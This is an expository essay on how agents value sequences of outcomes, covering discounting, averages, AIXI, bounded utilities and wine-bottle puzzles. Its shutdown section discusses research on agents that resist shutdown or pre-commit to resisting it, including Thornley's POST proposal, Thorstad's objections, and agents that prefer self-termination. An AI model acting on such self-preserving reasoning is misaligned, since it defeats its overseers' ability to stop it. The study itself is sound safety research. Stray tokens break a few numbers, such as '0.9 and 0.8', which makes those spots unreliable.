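Designers sometimes add a constant to each step's reward on purpose. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is about language models that solve maths problems and get a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A small penalty for every step of reasoning works like discounting here. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 100 steps is worth about 0.905, and one after 200 steps about 0.819. A penalty of 0.001 per step gives nearly the same values, 0.9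 and 0.8. Training with the discounted reward made the models' responses substantially shorter without reducing accuracy, until the responses became shorter than a certain length and accuracy began to fall.

Choosing the right zero doesn't remove Schwarz's main worry, which is that a plain sum rules out preferring a short, happy life to a very long, barely tolerable one. If a barely tolerable stage has any positive value, enough such stages will outweigh the happy life, and if it has none, the agent has no reason to want one more. A plain sum therefore can't represent the preferences of someone who would welcome another barely tolerable stage but wouldn't give up a happy life for any number of them.

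### Averages

An obvious fix is to divide the total by the number of stages. The short life then scores higher, 10 to 1. Adding a constant to every stage changes every average by the same amount, so the position of the zero no longer affects the ranking.

Schwarz also rejects ranking sequences by their average value. A life in which every stage is worth −10 has a higher average than a life with one stage worth −11, so under this rule the agent should prefer the first life, however long it lasts. His other counterexample starts with six stages worth 10 each. Adding a miserable stage worth −5 gives an average of 55/7, or about 7.86, while adding three mediocre stages worth 3 each gives 69/9, or about 7.67. Under the rule, the miserable ending is better because it is shorter. Schwarz allows that someone might have such preferences, but he doesn't think rationality can require them.

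Averaging also makes the value of the next step depend on the past. A step worth 6 raises the average of an agent whose earlier steps were worth 5 each, but lowers the average of one whose earlier steps were worth 10 each. The second agent would rather stop, even though both face the same future.

### A utility for the whole sequence only

Schwarz thinks that only the whole sequence of stages has a utility, which measures how much the agent prefers that sequence to others and needn't be derived from how much the agent likes each stage. An agent can then rank a short, happy life above every barely tolerable one, however long. The choice of zero point doesn't matter either, because adding a constant to every utility raises all sequences by the same amount, whatever their length.

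The agent loses the compact storage that a sum allows. It also loses any guidance on how to trade length against quality, because the theory permits every ranking of lives, including those that averages produce.

An agent's preferences can also change during a sequence, so we need to know which of its rankings counts. Schwarz says it is the one the agent has when it makes its first choice. He adds that the agent should predict what its later self will choose, just as it would predict another agent's choices. Every problem with many steps then becomes a single choice in which later choices are part of what the agent has to predict.

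Schwarz doubts that this solution works for beliefs. Suppose someone flips a fair coin while you sleep. If it lands heads, you die soon after waking. If it lands tails, you live for 99 more days. You want your beliefs to be accurate, and each day's penalty is the squared distance between your credence in heads and the truth. If you would find out the result on the second day after tails, you minimise the expected average penalty by waking up 99% confident in heads, because an error after tails affects only one day in 99. If you would never find out after tails, you minimise the expected total penalty by waking up only 1% confident in heads, because an error after tails counts 99 times. The sensible credence is 50% in both cases. The question is what you ought to believe, so we can't answer it by saying that you happen to prefer one sequence of beliefs to another.

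A compromise is to keep the sum and add one number for the state in which a sequence leaves the agent. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) uses this to model people who compare fragments of an agent's behaviour, where the agent carries on after the fragment ends. In the job-or-training problem, one fragment might show two days of training and another three days at the job. Their sums are 0 and 1.5. If the person values ending up trained at 9 and untrained at 5, the fragments are worth 9 and 6.5, so the training is better. The ranking still depends on where zero is set, because adding 3 to every day would make the fragments worth 15 and 15.5, and the job would then be better.

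### Hypotheses that stop predicting

Sequences of different lengths also come up in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its environment that a computer program can express, gives simpler hypotheses more weight, and maximises its expected total reward. Some of these programs predict a finite number of observations and then produce no more, and no algorithm can reliably filter these programs out. Under such a hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and we have to decide what the missing probability means.

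*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two interpretations of the missing probability. The usual one is that it is the chance that the agent dies at that point. The agent then needs a utility for sequences that stop, and the standard choice is the discounted total of the rewards it has collected so far.

Alternatively, the world goes on but the hypothesis doesn't cover what happens next. The missing probability could then belong to any continuation, so the hypothesis fits a set of probability distributions. The agent needs a rule for choosing plans despite this uncertainty. Wyeth and Hutter study a pessimistic rule, which rates each plan by the lowest expected utility that any distribution in the set gives it.

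They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism. The pessimistic rule does have a technical advantage. Under suitable conditions, it lets a computation approximate the value of a plan from below, which the death reading doesn't always allow when rewards can be negative. Both readings extend to utility functions that aren't sums of rewards, and a best plan exists if the utility function satisfies a continuity condition.

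Their "perilous" environment shows how much the interpretation matters. At every step the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has a one-half chance of ending the sequence before the reward arrives. The steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

Always choosing action 1 is worth 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a 1/2ᵗ chance of surviving to collect the payment at step t, and that step also has weight 1/2ᵗ. On the death reading, always choosing action 2 is therefore worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3, so always choosing action 1 is better.

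Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes action 1's reward to −2 and action 2's to −1. The safe plan is then worth −2 and the risky plan is worth −1 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = −1/3, so the risky plan is now better.

The reversal can happen even when every reward is positive. Adding a constant c to each step's reward adds c to the value of the safe plan but only c/3 to the value of the risky one, because the agent's expected weighted survival time is a third as long under the risky plan. Subtracting 1/2 from each reward makes both plans worth 1/2. Subtracting 0.6 instead still leaves every reward positive, but the agent then prefers the risky plan, which is certain to kill it eventually.

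There is no reversal on the pessimistic reading. Rewards in this environment are only 1 or 2, so the worst case after the predictions stop is a reward of 1 at every remaining step. Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the risky plan worth more than 2/3. The sum is 4/3.

| | Always action 1 | Always action 2, if stopping means death | Always action 2, under pessimistic ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
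| Original payments | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 3 subtracted from each | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

The risky plan is better in both rows of the last column. Every sequence is endless on the ignorance reading, so subtracting 3 lowers the value of every plan by 3 and leaves their ranking unchanged. If the agent thought a payment of 0 was also possible, the risky plan would be worth 2/3 before the subtraction and −7/3 after it, and the safe plan would be better both times. On this reading, the agent's choice therefore doesn't depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set, but it does depend on the worst payment the agent considers possible.

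### Agents that prefer to end

The interpretation of a stopped sequence as death comes from Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They prove that an agent that maximises expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state it can never leave, where the reward is always 0. The agent's designer doesn't have to specify this 0, because a sequence that has stopped adds nothing more to the sum.

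Death has an implicit reward of 0, which doesn't change when a designer shifts the other rewards. Death is therefore the worst outcome for the agent if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are non-negative and some other action has a positive value, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action as soon as one is available.

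This also explains the reversal in Schwarz's example. Adding ten empty stages worth 0 to the short life makes his two lives equally long. If we then subtract 2 from every stage, including the empty ones, the long life is worth −11 and the short one 8 − 20 = −12, so the long life is still better by 1. The ranking flips only if we subtract 2 from the stages the agent lives through and leave the empty ones at 0.

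An agent that doesn't know its environment also never observes its own death, which makes the risk of dying hard to learn. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to the perilous environment and to a harmless version in which action 2 always yields 2. Each time it takes action 2 and survives, the odds that the environment is perilous halve. After ten survivals they are 1 to 1,024, and the agent values the risky plan at almost 2, because only its death would have been evidence of the peril. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying goes to zero along the sequence it experiences, whatever the true risk, though it may still believe that actions it has never tried would kill it.

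They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it became able to. They concede that an agent that wants to stop existing poses its own dangers, and that it would be hard to give it a reasonably safe way to do so.

### Preferences only between sequences of the same length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents not to compare sequences of different lengths. His condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), allows an agent to prefer one sequence to another only if both last the same number of steps. The length of a sequence is the time until the agent receives a shutdown signal. Being hit by a car doesn't shorten a robot's sequence, so the robot still has a reason to look before crossing the road.

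The proposal responds to a theorem that Thornley published in 2024. Suppose an agent satisfies some standard conditions on preference and cares about its shutdown button only for what follows. It will stop people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects from continuing to run, and press the button itself if it prefers what it expects after shutdown. It will reliably leave the button alone only if it finds the two exactly equally good and interfering has some downside, and the slightest improvement to either one breaks the tie.

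POST drops the first of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that the agent can compare any two lotteries, so their theorem doesn't apply. A POST agent prefers the sequence (1, 2) to (1, 1), but it has no preference between (1) and either of them. No single utility function can represent these preferences, because (1) would need the same utility as both of the others. For Thornley, having no preference means choosing at random.

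The shift by a constant is harmless for such an agent. We could even add a different constant for each length, since the agent never compares the totals of sequences that differ in length.

Real actions rarely fix the length of a sequence, but they make some lengths more likely than others. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability among things it has no preference between. Together with POST, this implies a condition he calls Neutrality. Under Neutrality, the agent chooses one action over another if it is better given some length and at least as good given every other possible length, regardless of how the two actions affect the probabilities of the lengths.

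In one of his examples, an agent that only wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. Resisting costs it one paperclip.

| | Shut down early | Shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (probability 0.1) | 2 paperclips (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the expected total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions one column at a time, finds that allowing shutdown is better in both columns, and allows it.

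Neutrality doesn't rank two actions when one is better for a short sequence and the other for a long one. Suppose one investment pays 1 dollar now and another pays 3 dollars later, which the agent receives only if the sequence is long. Thornley adds conditions under which the agent sums an action's expected utilities given each length and ignores how likely each length is, so it acts as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. With equal scales for both lengths, the first investment scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent patiently chooses the second.

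### Objections to the proposal

Agents with gaps in their preferences may be easy to exploit. A POST agent that holds (1, 2) might swap it for (1), and then swap (1) for (1, 1), ending up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider sticking to the plan irrational, but Thornley's reply only requires that it be possible.

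Thornley also admits that neutral agents are reckless. Suppose an agent can earn a dollar honestly or steal two dollars, and will earn another 100 if it is still running afterwards. The probability that it is still running is 0.99 after honest work but only 0.01 after theft. Theft yields a dollar more than honest work whether the agent is shut down early (2 dollars against 1) or late (102 against 101). So the neutral agent steals, although honest work has an expected total of 100 dollars and theft only 3. Thornley answers that we can shut this agent down and retrain it to care about theft.

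That answer depends on the agent never resisting shutdown, and Thornley describes a case in which it would arrange to resist in advance. The agent is about to receive good or bad news, each with a probability of one half. After bad news, it will earn 2 and shut down late. After good news, it has an 80% chance of earning 2 and shutting down early, and a 20% chance of earning 5 and shutting down late. Before the news arrives, it can build a robot that lowers the chance of an early shutdown after good news to 20%. An early shutdown is worth 2 with or without the robot. But the robot raises the expected utility given a late shutdown from 2.5 to about 3.33, because more of the late shutdowns now follow good news, so the agent builds it. If building the robot reduces every payoff by 1, the two figures fall to 1 and about 2.33, both lower than without the robot, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley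 therefore wants us to make such commitments greatly reduce the agent's utility.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that ignoring length makes agents much less useful. He compares a POST agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he is better off not paying whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that paying makes jail less likely.

Thorstad criticizes a training method that *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests on reinforcement learning agents and language models. The method lowers an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing sequences of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. In simple grid worlds, the agents collect coins and can step on a button that makes the game longer. Cullen and colleagues measure an agent's usefulness by dividing the number of coins it collects by the most it could have collected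 in a game of that length. The trained agents come close to the maximum.

The usefulness measure leaves out the agent's choice of game length. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet both get a perfect usefulness score. Thorstad points out that we can make the loss as large as we like by adding coins to the long game, and he notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this omission.

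In reply to the comparison with the tax dodger, Thornley argues that the dodger makes a mistake because he prefers paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. A POST agent has no such preference between a long game and a short one, so it loses nothing by its own standards. This clears the agent of irrationality, but Thorstad objects to what its users lose, which is 97 dollars out of 100 in Thornley's own example of theft.

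Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without POST. Thorstad argues that Thornley's theorem doesn't settle this, because it doesn't involve anyone asking the agent to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about what people want would likewise take a request to shut down into account, as evidence that carrying on would do harm. Thornley intends POST for agents in which training has failed to produce that kind of care, and he thinks such failures are likely enough to prepare for. Thorstad thinks nobody has yet shown that they would be bad enough to make an agent cause a catastrophe after people had plainly asked it to stop.

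## Infinite sequences: totals, averages and the existence of a best plan

When every sequence goes on forever, an agent no longer has to compare lengths, but its totals may be infinite. In the job-or-training problem, the job brings 0.5 a day and a trained agent gets 0.9 a day. Both add up to infinity, so the plain sum doesn't rank one above the other, or either of them above a sequence with one good day every thousand years.

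### Weights with a finite sum

The usual repair is to multiply each step utility by a weight and choose weights that add up to a finite number. Number the steps from 1, and write wₖ for the weight of step k and Wₖ for the sum of all weights from step k on. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the value of a sequence from step k on as

Vₖ = (wₖuₖ + wₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁ + wₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂ + …) / Wₖ

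This is a weighted average of the step utilities still to come, so it lies between 0 and 1 if they do. Dividing by Wₖ doesn't affect the agent's choices at step k, because Wₖ is the same for every plan.

For geometric weights, this division means multiplying the discounted total by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.9, the total for the job forever falls from 5 to 0.5 and the total for the trained wage forever falls from 9 to 0.9, so a constant sequence has the same value as each of its steps. Without this factor, raising γ to 0.99 would raise the value of the job forever from 5 to 50, although the job is no better.

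A weighted sum gives two sequences the same value when their weighted differences cancel. With γ = 0.5, for example, a 1 followed by zeros forever is worth the same as a 0 followed by ones forever. An agent with these weights is indifferent between the two, so the tie is not a defect if the weights are right. Near-ties are more of a practical problem, because a small error in the agent's estimates can easily be larger than the difference in value. If two sequences agree for the first 100 steps, then with γ = 0.9 their normalised values differ by less than 0.00003, even if one is perfect from then on and the other is worthless.

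### The long-run average

Another repair is to weight all steps equally. The agent averages the utilities of the first m steps and takes the limit as m grows. The job then scores 0.5 and the trained wage 0.9, and the agent needs no discount factor.

However, no finite number of steps affects this limit. An agent that trains straight away has a long-run average of 0.9, and so does one that spends ten thousand years at the job before it trains. Even infinitely many bad days make no difference if they become rare enough. Suppose a trained agent gets nothing on days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The first million days include only a thousand of these, and the average still tends to 0.9.

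Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that if each step is independent of the past, an agent can do anything for the first k steps, follow the best plan afterwards, and get the same average as if it had followed the best plan throughout. This is true for every k, so an agent that cares only about the average never has a reason to start following the best plan now rather than later.

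The average may also have no limit. Hutter's example is a sequence of ones and zeros in which each run is twice as long as the last: one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s, and so on. After the first four runs, the agent has received 5 ones in 15 steps, an average of 1/3. After the fifth, it has received 21 in 31, an average of about 0.68. The average falls to 1/3 by the end of every run of zeros and rises to about 2/3 by the end of every later run of ones.

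### Comparing running totals

The overtaking criterion compares running totals step by step, so neither total needs to have a limit. One sequence is better than another if, from some step on, its running total is always higher. Training first gives a total of 0.9(n − 2) after n days, and the job gives 0.5n. Training is behind on day 4, with 1.8 against 2, but ahead from day 5 on, starting with 2.7 against 2.5. Unlike the average, this criterion also ranks training later below training immediately. An agent that works for one day and then trains ends up permanently 0.4 behind one that trains immediately.

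The criterion ignores when a given amount of utility arrives. If one sequence has a single 1 at the first step and another has a single 1 at step one million, their running totals are equal from step one million on, so neither is better by this criterion. Blackwell optimality, which requires a plan to be best for every discount factor close enough to 1, would favour the earlier 1.

Some pairs have no ranking because the lead keeps changing. Compare these sequences:

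- A: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, …
- B: 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, …

The running total of A minus the running total of B is 1, 0, −1, 0, repeating forever. Both sequences have a long-run average of 1/2. Under the overtaking criterion, however, they are unranked, not equally good. If they were equally good, lowering the first step of A from 1 to 0.9 would make A worse than B, but the two remain unranked. This is a gap in the agent's preferences, like the gaps Thornley's agents have when they compare sequences of different lengths.

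### How far ahead the weights reach

If an agent uses weights with a finite sum, we can ask how much of the future they cover in practice. Hutter's *effective horizon* at step k is the smallest h such that the steps from k + h on have at most half of the weight that remains at step k. With geometric weights, the share left after h steps is γʰ. Setting this to 1/2 gives

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

For γ = 0.9 this is 6.6, so the effective horizon is 7 steps. For γ = 0.99 it is 69 steps.

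Half of the weight still lies beyond the effective horizon, so the word "horizon" can mislead. An agent with γ = 0.95 has an effective horizon of 14 steps, and Hutter remarks that it can't or won't plan further than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. But it would prefer a sequence of 0 for 14 steps and 1 at every step afterwards to a steady 0.4, because the first sequence has a normalised value of 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49. It does, however, give little weight to differences that only begin after a hundred steps.

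Geometric weights have the same effective horizon at every age, but other weights don't. Hutter compares several families of weights, and the numbers below are for particular members of each. The last row comes from his 2003 discussion.

| Discount | Weight of step k | Effective horizon at step 10 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime of 10,000 steps | 1 up to step 10,000, then 0 | about 5,000 | about 4,500 |
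| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | 0.99ᵏ | 69 | 69 |
| Quadratic | 1/(k(k + 1)) | 10 | 1,000 |
| Power | 1/k^1.5 | about 30 | about 3,000 |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(k ln² k) | about 80 | about a million |
| Universal | 2^(−K(k)) | no formula | grows faster than any computable function |

In the quadratic row, the weight on step k is 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the weights from step k on add up to 1/k. The weights from step 2k on add up to half of that, 1/(2k), so the agent always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. Each step keeps the same weight as the agent gets older, so the agent doesn't change its mind about a plan merely because time has passed.

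A growing horizon matters most for agents that have to learn. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. Hutter notes that with any fixed γ below 1, even an agent that plans perfectly can get stuck on the worse machine forever. Trying the other machine can mean a lower expected payout now, and the gains from finding a better one barely count beyond the horizon set by γ. With quadratic weights, the horizon grows as the agent ages, so those gains count for more. Hutter's earlier results show that the agent then eventually does as well as if it had known the payouts from the start.

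### Choosing a horizon for AIXI

AIXI is meant to work in any computable environment, so its designer can't base the horizon on a particular task. Hutter called the choice of horizon the only significant arbitrariness in the model. Equal weights up to a fixed lifetime are correct if the designer knows the lifetime, but people usually decide how long to run a system after seeing how well it does. Geometric weights fit an agent with a constant chance of surviving each step, but someone still has to pick the time scale of 1/(1 − γ) steps.

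Weights that fall as a power of k need no such time scale. Hutter found this attractive, and observed that people aged k years don't usually plan more than about the next k years. But he was uneasy about building any such limit into the theory, and in 2003 he preferred the universal discount, which is based on K(k), the length of the shortest program that prints k. A designer who wants a less patient agent can still get one by making later rewards smaller. By 2006 Hutter was recommending quadratic weights.

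The universal discount is odd in that its weights go up and down. The shortest program that prints 1,000,000 is far shorter than the one for a typical seven-digit number, so step 1,000,000 has a greater weight than most steps around it. It is hard to think of an agent that would want such weights.

Hutter also considered having no horizon. At each step, the agent would take an action that is best for arbitrarily long lifetimes. He shows that this can fail, using an agent that earns l days of holiday by working for √l days in a row. A day of holiday is worth 1 and a day of work is worth 0. With a lifetime of 110 days, the best plan is to work for 10 days and take the other 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give only 72 days of holiday. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, the agent should work for the first 100. The longer the lifetime, the longer the agent should work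 first, so an agent that always does what is best for long enough lifetimes works forever and gets nothing.

Good endless plans exist in this example. The agent can work for one day and take one off, then work two and take four off, then work three and take nine off, and so on. After 100 rounds, 98.5% of its days have been holidays, and the share tends to 1. The problem comes from choosing each action by a limit over finite lifetimes without checking the value of the resulting endless sequence.

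### When the average and the discounted value agree

Hutter proves that if the long-run average has a limit, and the discounted value Vₖ has a limit as k grows, then the two limits are equal. The limit of Vₖ is how good the future looks to an agent that gets older and older. The result holds for every sequence of bounded step utilities and for all weights that are positive, never increase from one step to the next, and have a finite sum.

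Which limit guarantees the other depends on how the effective horizon grows:

- If it grows in proportion to k or faster, then whenever the average has a limit, so does the discounted value.
- If it grows in proportion to k or more slowly, then whenever the discounted value has a limit, so does the average.

Power weights, including the quadratic ones, meet both conditions, so for them one limit exists exactly when the other does. Strictly speaking, Hutter's conditions are about the ratio Wₖ/wₖ, which is closely related to the effective horizon and equals 10 for geometric weights with γ = 0.9.

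Intuitively, the average and the discounted value each settle down if the runs of good and bad steps are short compared with the number of steps the quantity covers. The average at step m covers all m steps so far, and the discounted value covers roughly one effective horizon. The table applies this to three sequences of alternating runs of ones and zeros.

| Length of the runs | Average | Geometric | Quadratic | Near-harmonic |
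|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | no limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 1/2 | no limit | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no limit | no limit | no limit | 1/2 |

In the first row, with γ = 0.9, the geometric value is 0.526 when the next step is a 1 and 0.474 when it is a 0. In the second row, the value swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1 because the runs eventually become much longer than the agent's fixed horizon.

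Hutter proves the first condition by rewriting the discounted value as a combination of ordinary averages. Because the weights never increase, each one is a sum of the later drops in weight, wᵢ = (wᵢ − wᵢ₊₁) + (wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ₊₂) + …, and each drop multiplies a plain sum of step utilities. If every average from step k − 1 on is within ε of its limit α, then Vₖ is within (1 + 2k·wₖ/Wₖ)ε of α. For quadratic weights, k·wₖ/Wₖ is k/(k + 1), so the error is always below 3ε. For geometric weights, k·wₖ/Wₖ is (1 − γ)k. With γ = 0.9, the error bound is 201ε at step 1,000 and keeps growing, so it does not guarantee that Vₖ approaches α.

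The theorem can fail if the weights ever increase. For example, if ones and zeros alternate and every 1 falls on a step of weight 0, the discounted value is 0 but the average is 1/2. The universal discount's weights sometimes increase, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

The theorem compares two ways of scoring the same sequence, and it doesn't imply that an agent maximising one score will also maximise the other. With γ = 0.5, training first has a normalised value of only 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, so the agent takes the job forever. Its average and its discounted value at every step are then both 0.5, as the theorem requires. An agent that maximised the average would train first and average 0.9.

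### A bottle that always improves

Even if every sequence has a well-defined utility between 0 and 1, there may be no best plan. Suppose a bottle of wine is worth (n + 1)/(n + 2) if the agent opens it after n years, and 0 if the agent never opens it. It is worth 1/2 now, 2/3 after a year and 10/11 after nine years. Waiting from year n to year n + 1 always adds 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), so whatever year the agent plans to open it, the next year would be better, but never opening it is the worst plan of all.

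The puzzle comes from a 1983 article in the journal *Noûs* by the philosopher John Pollock, who asked when we should drink a bottle of "EverBetter Wine", which keeps improving forever. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints the passage. Hutter's 2006 paper has a version with the same structure, in which an agent gets a single reward of (k − 1)/k if it first acts at step k. If the agent has a known lifetime of m steps, it should act at step m, but without an end date there is no last step to wait for.

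*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2004) discusses several related puzzles. In one, Donald Trump is in Purgatory and God offers him two days in Heaven for every day he first spends in Hell. He accepts. God repeats the offer at the end of each day in Hell, and Trump accepts every time, so he stays in Hell forever. Arntzenius and colleagues say his mistake is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept.

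Some decision theorists respond to such puzzles by requiring utilities to be bounded. Arntzenius and colleagues regard that as a last resort, and one of their own examples shows that it doesn't always guarantee a best choice. God lets you choose any finite lifespan, and your utility rises with its length but never passes a fixed bound, so there is still no best choice. They suggest picking a very long lifespan, which gets you close to the bound.

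That advice does depend on the bound. An agent that opens the bottle after 98 years gets 0.99, and no other plan improves on this by more than 0.01. If utility is bounded, then for any margin, however small, some plan comes within that margin of every alternative. If utility instead rose by 1 with every year of life, then for any choice and any margin, some other choice would be better by more than that margin. Arntzenius and colleagues think we could then only rank the options, without calling any of them right.

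In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) concludes that rational agents shouldn't look for optimal plans, because no definition of an optimal plan makes finding one a sensible goal. He describes decision-making as a process of improvement that never ends. In the wine bottle example, the agent would also need a rule for when to stop improving its plan, or it would never drink the wine.

### Continuity

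There is no best plan for the bottle because its utility has a jump at infinity. Opening it after 100 years is worth more than opening it after 10, and opening it after 1,000 is worth more still. The longer the wait, the more the plan resembles never opening the bottle, which is worth 0.

A sequence utility without such jumps is *continuous*, meaning that for every sequence and every margin ε, there is some n such that all sequences with the same first n steps have utilities within ε of that sequence's utility. The utility in the bottle example is not continuous at the sequence in which the agent waits forever. After any number of years of waiting, some continuations are still worth almost 1, while waiting forever is worth 0.

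If the step utilities are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, the utility is continuous. When two sequences agree for the first n steps, their utilities can differ only through the later steps, whose total weight shrinks to zero as n grows. With γ = 0.9 and normalised values, the first 44 steps fix the utility of any sequence to within 0.01.

Wyeth and Hutter use continuity to prove that their generalised version of AIXI has a best plan. Their argument relies on there being only finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and it goes roughly as follows:

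1. Take an endless list of plans whose expected utilities approach the highest level that plans can approach.
2. There are only finitely many first actions, so infinitely many plans on the list share one. Keep those plans.
3. Among them, infinitely many also respond in the same way to every possible first observation. Keep those, and continue in this way for later steps.
4. The choices fixed along the way make up a single plan. For any n, it agrees with infinitely many plans on the list for the first n steps.
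5. By continuity, agreeing for long enough means having almost the same expected utility. The new plan therefore reaches the level that the list only approached.

The first four steps of this argument hold for the bottle. The plans on the list are to open the bottle later and later, so the plan built from them is to wait forever. The last step fails because that plan is worth 0, while the values of the plans on the list approach 1. If we discount the bottle with γ = 0.9, the last step also holds, and the best plan is to open it after two years, for a value of about 0.61.

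Continuity is sufficient for a best plan but not necessary. Armstrong's agent has utility 1 if it never takes action b and 0 if it ever does. This utility is discontinuous, because a single b lowers it from 1 to 0 however late the agent takes it. Its best plan is still always to take a. The utility jumps up at the endless sequence of a's, and only a downward jump can leave an agent without a best plan. In the bottle example, if an unopened bottle were worth 1, the best plan would be never to drink it.

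The long-run average is discontinuous everywhere, because any finite beginning can continue with ones forever or with zeros forever. Wyeth and Hutter warn that when an agent's preferences depend on the infinite tail of a sequence, there is often no best plan. In their example, an agent gets an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t for first taking a certain action at step t. This is the bottle example with t = n + 2. The agent should act at some point, but acting one step later always gives a higher reward.

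An agent with a preference about the tail of a sequence may fail to follow a best plan even when one exists. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that Fred must say "0" or "1" on each of infinitely many occasions, and wins a large prize if he says "1" infinitely often. Always saying "1" is a best plan. But no single answer affects whether he wins, so if he thinks his present answer has no influence on his later ones, he is indifferent every time and may say "0" forever. They hold that if Fred could have formed an intention at the start that made him likely to keep saying "1", he was irrational not to form it. If he could not, they find no irrational decision in the sequence.

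They defend the more general claim that when an agent meets disaster only because it can't bind itself to a plan, the disaster doesn't count against the theory that guided its choices. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising consequences for other debates in decision theory and recommends rejecting it.

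## Bounding the total instead of each step

Discounting keeps an endless total finite by giving later steps less weight. An agent can instead add up its step utilities at full weight and then apply a bounded, increasing function f to the total S. For totals of 0 or more, a simple choice is f(S) = S/(1 + S). It gives 0.5 for a total of 1, 0.75 for a total of 3 and 0.99 for a total of 99, and it never reaches 1.

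If the agent knows which sequence each plan will produce, f has no effect on its choices, because the sequence with the higher S also has the higher f(S). f matters only when the agent is uncertain and compares plans by their average f(S). Because the curve flattens as S grows, a gain in S raises f(S) less than an equal loss lowers it. The agent is therefore risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure total to a gamble with the same average.

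### How the past changes a gamble

Suppose the agent has one choice left, between a sure 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble averages 1.5, so an agent that maximises its expected total takes it. With f(S) = S/(1 + S), the choice depends on what the agent has already collected:

| Past total | Take the sure 1 | Take the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.9167 | 0.9188 |

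With a past total of 10, for example, the sure thing gives 11/12 and the gamble gives the average of 13/14 and 10/11. The agent takes the sure thing if its past total is below 2 and gambles if it is above 2. The curve bends sharply between 0 and 3 but is nearly straight between 10 and 13, so in the higher range the agent behaves almost as if it were maximising the expected total.

Future value has the same effect as past value. An agent that has nothing yet but is certain to receive 10 tomorrow faces the same final totals as one that received 10 yesterday, so it gambles too. If an agent with a past total of 0 must make the same choice ten times in a row, it prefers ten gambles (0.929) to ten sure things (0.909), though it would refuse a single gamble.

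### The exponential exception

The function f(S) = 1 − e^(−S) also rises from 0 towards 1, but with it the past doesn't matter. If the agent has collected s and will collect a further x, then

f(s + x) = 1 − e^(−s) × e^(−x)

The past appears only as the positive factor e^(−s), which is the same for every plan, so the best plan is always the one with the lowest average e^(−x). That average is 0.368 for the sure 1 and 0.525 for the gamble, so the agent takes the sure 1 whatever its past. With f(S) = 1 − e^(−S/10), which curves less, it always takes the gamble.

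A step worth u is like a lottery ticket that wins with probability 1 − e^(−u). The agent maximises the chance that at least one ticket wins, which is 1 − e^(−S). If an earlier ticket has won, nothing the agent does now matters. If none has, the agent is in the same position as at the start, so in both cases its best choice doesn't depend on the earlier steps.

Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, describe Howard and Matheson's 1972 result that only linear and exponential functions have this independence from the past. None of these functions is bounded in both directions if the total can be any real number. The function 1 − e^(−S) stays between 0 and 1 only because S can't be negative; at S = −10 it would be about −22,000. So an agent whose total can go arbitrarily far up and down can't have both a bounded utility and choices that ignore the past.

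With discounting, the agent's choice can depend on the step number. If S is the discounted total, a reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ before it is added to S, so the same gamble has smaller stakes at later steps. For the agent with f(S) = 1 − e^(−S), the past total still cancels, but the agent has to keep track of the step number. With γ = 0.9, it takes the sure 1 up to step 6 and gambles from step 7 on.

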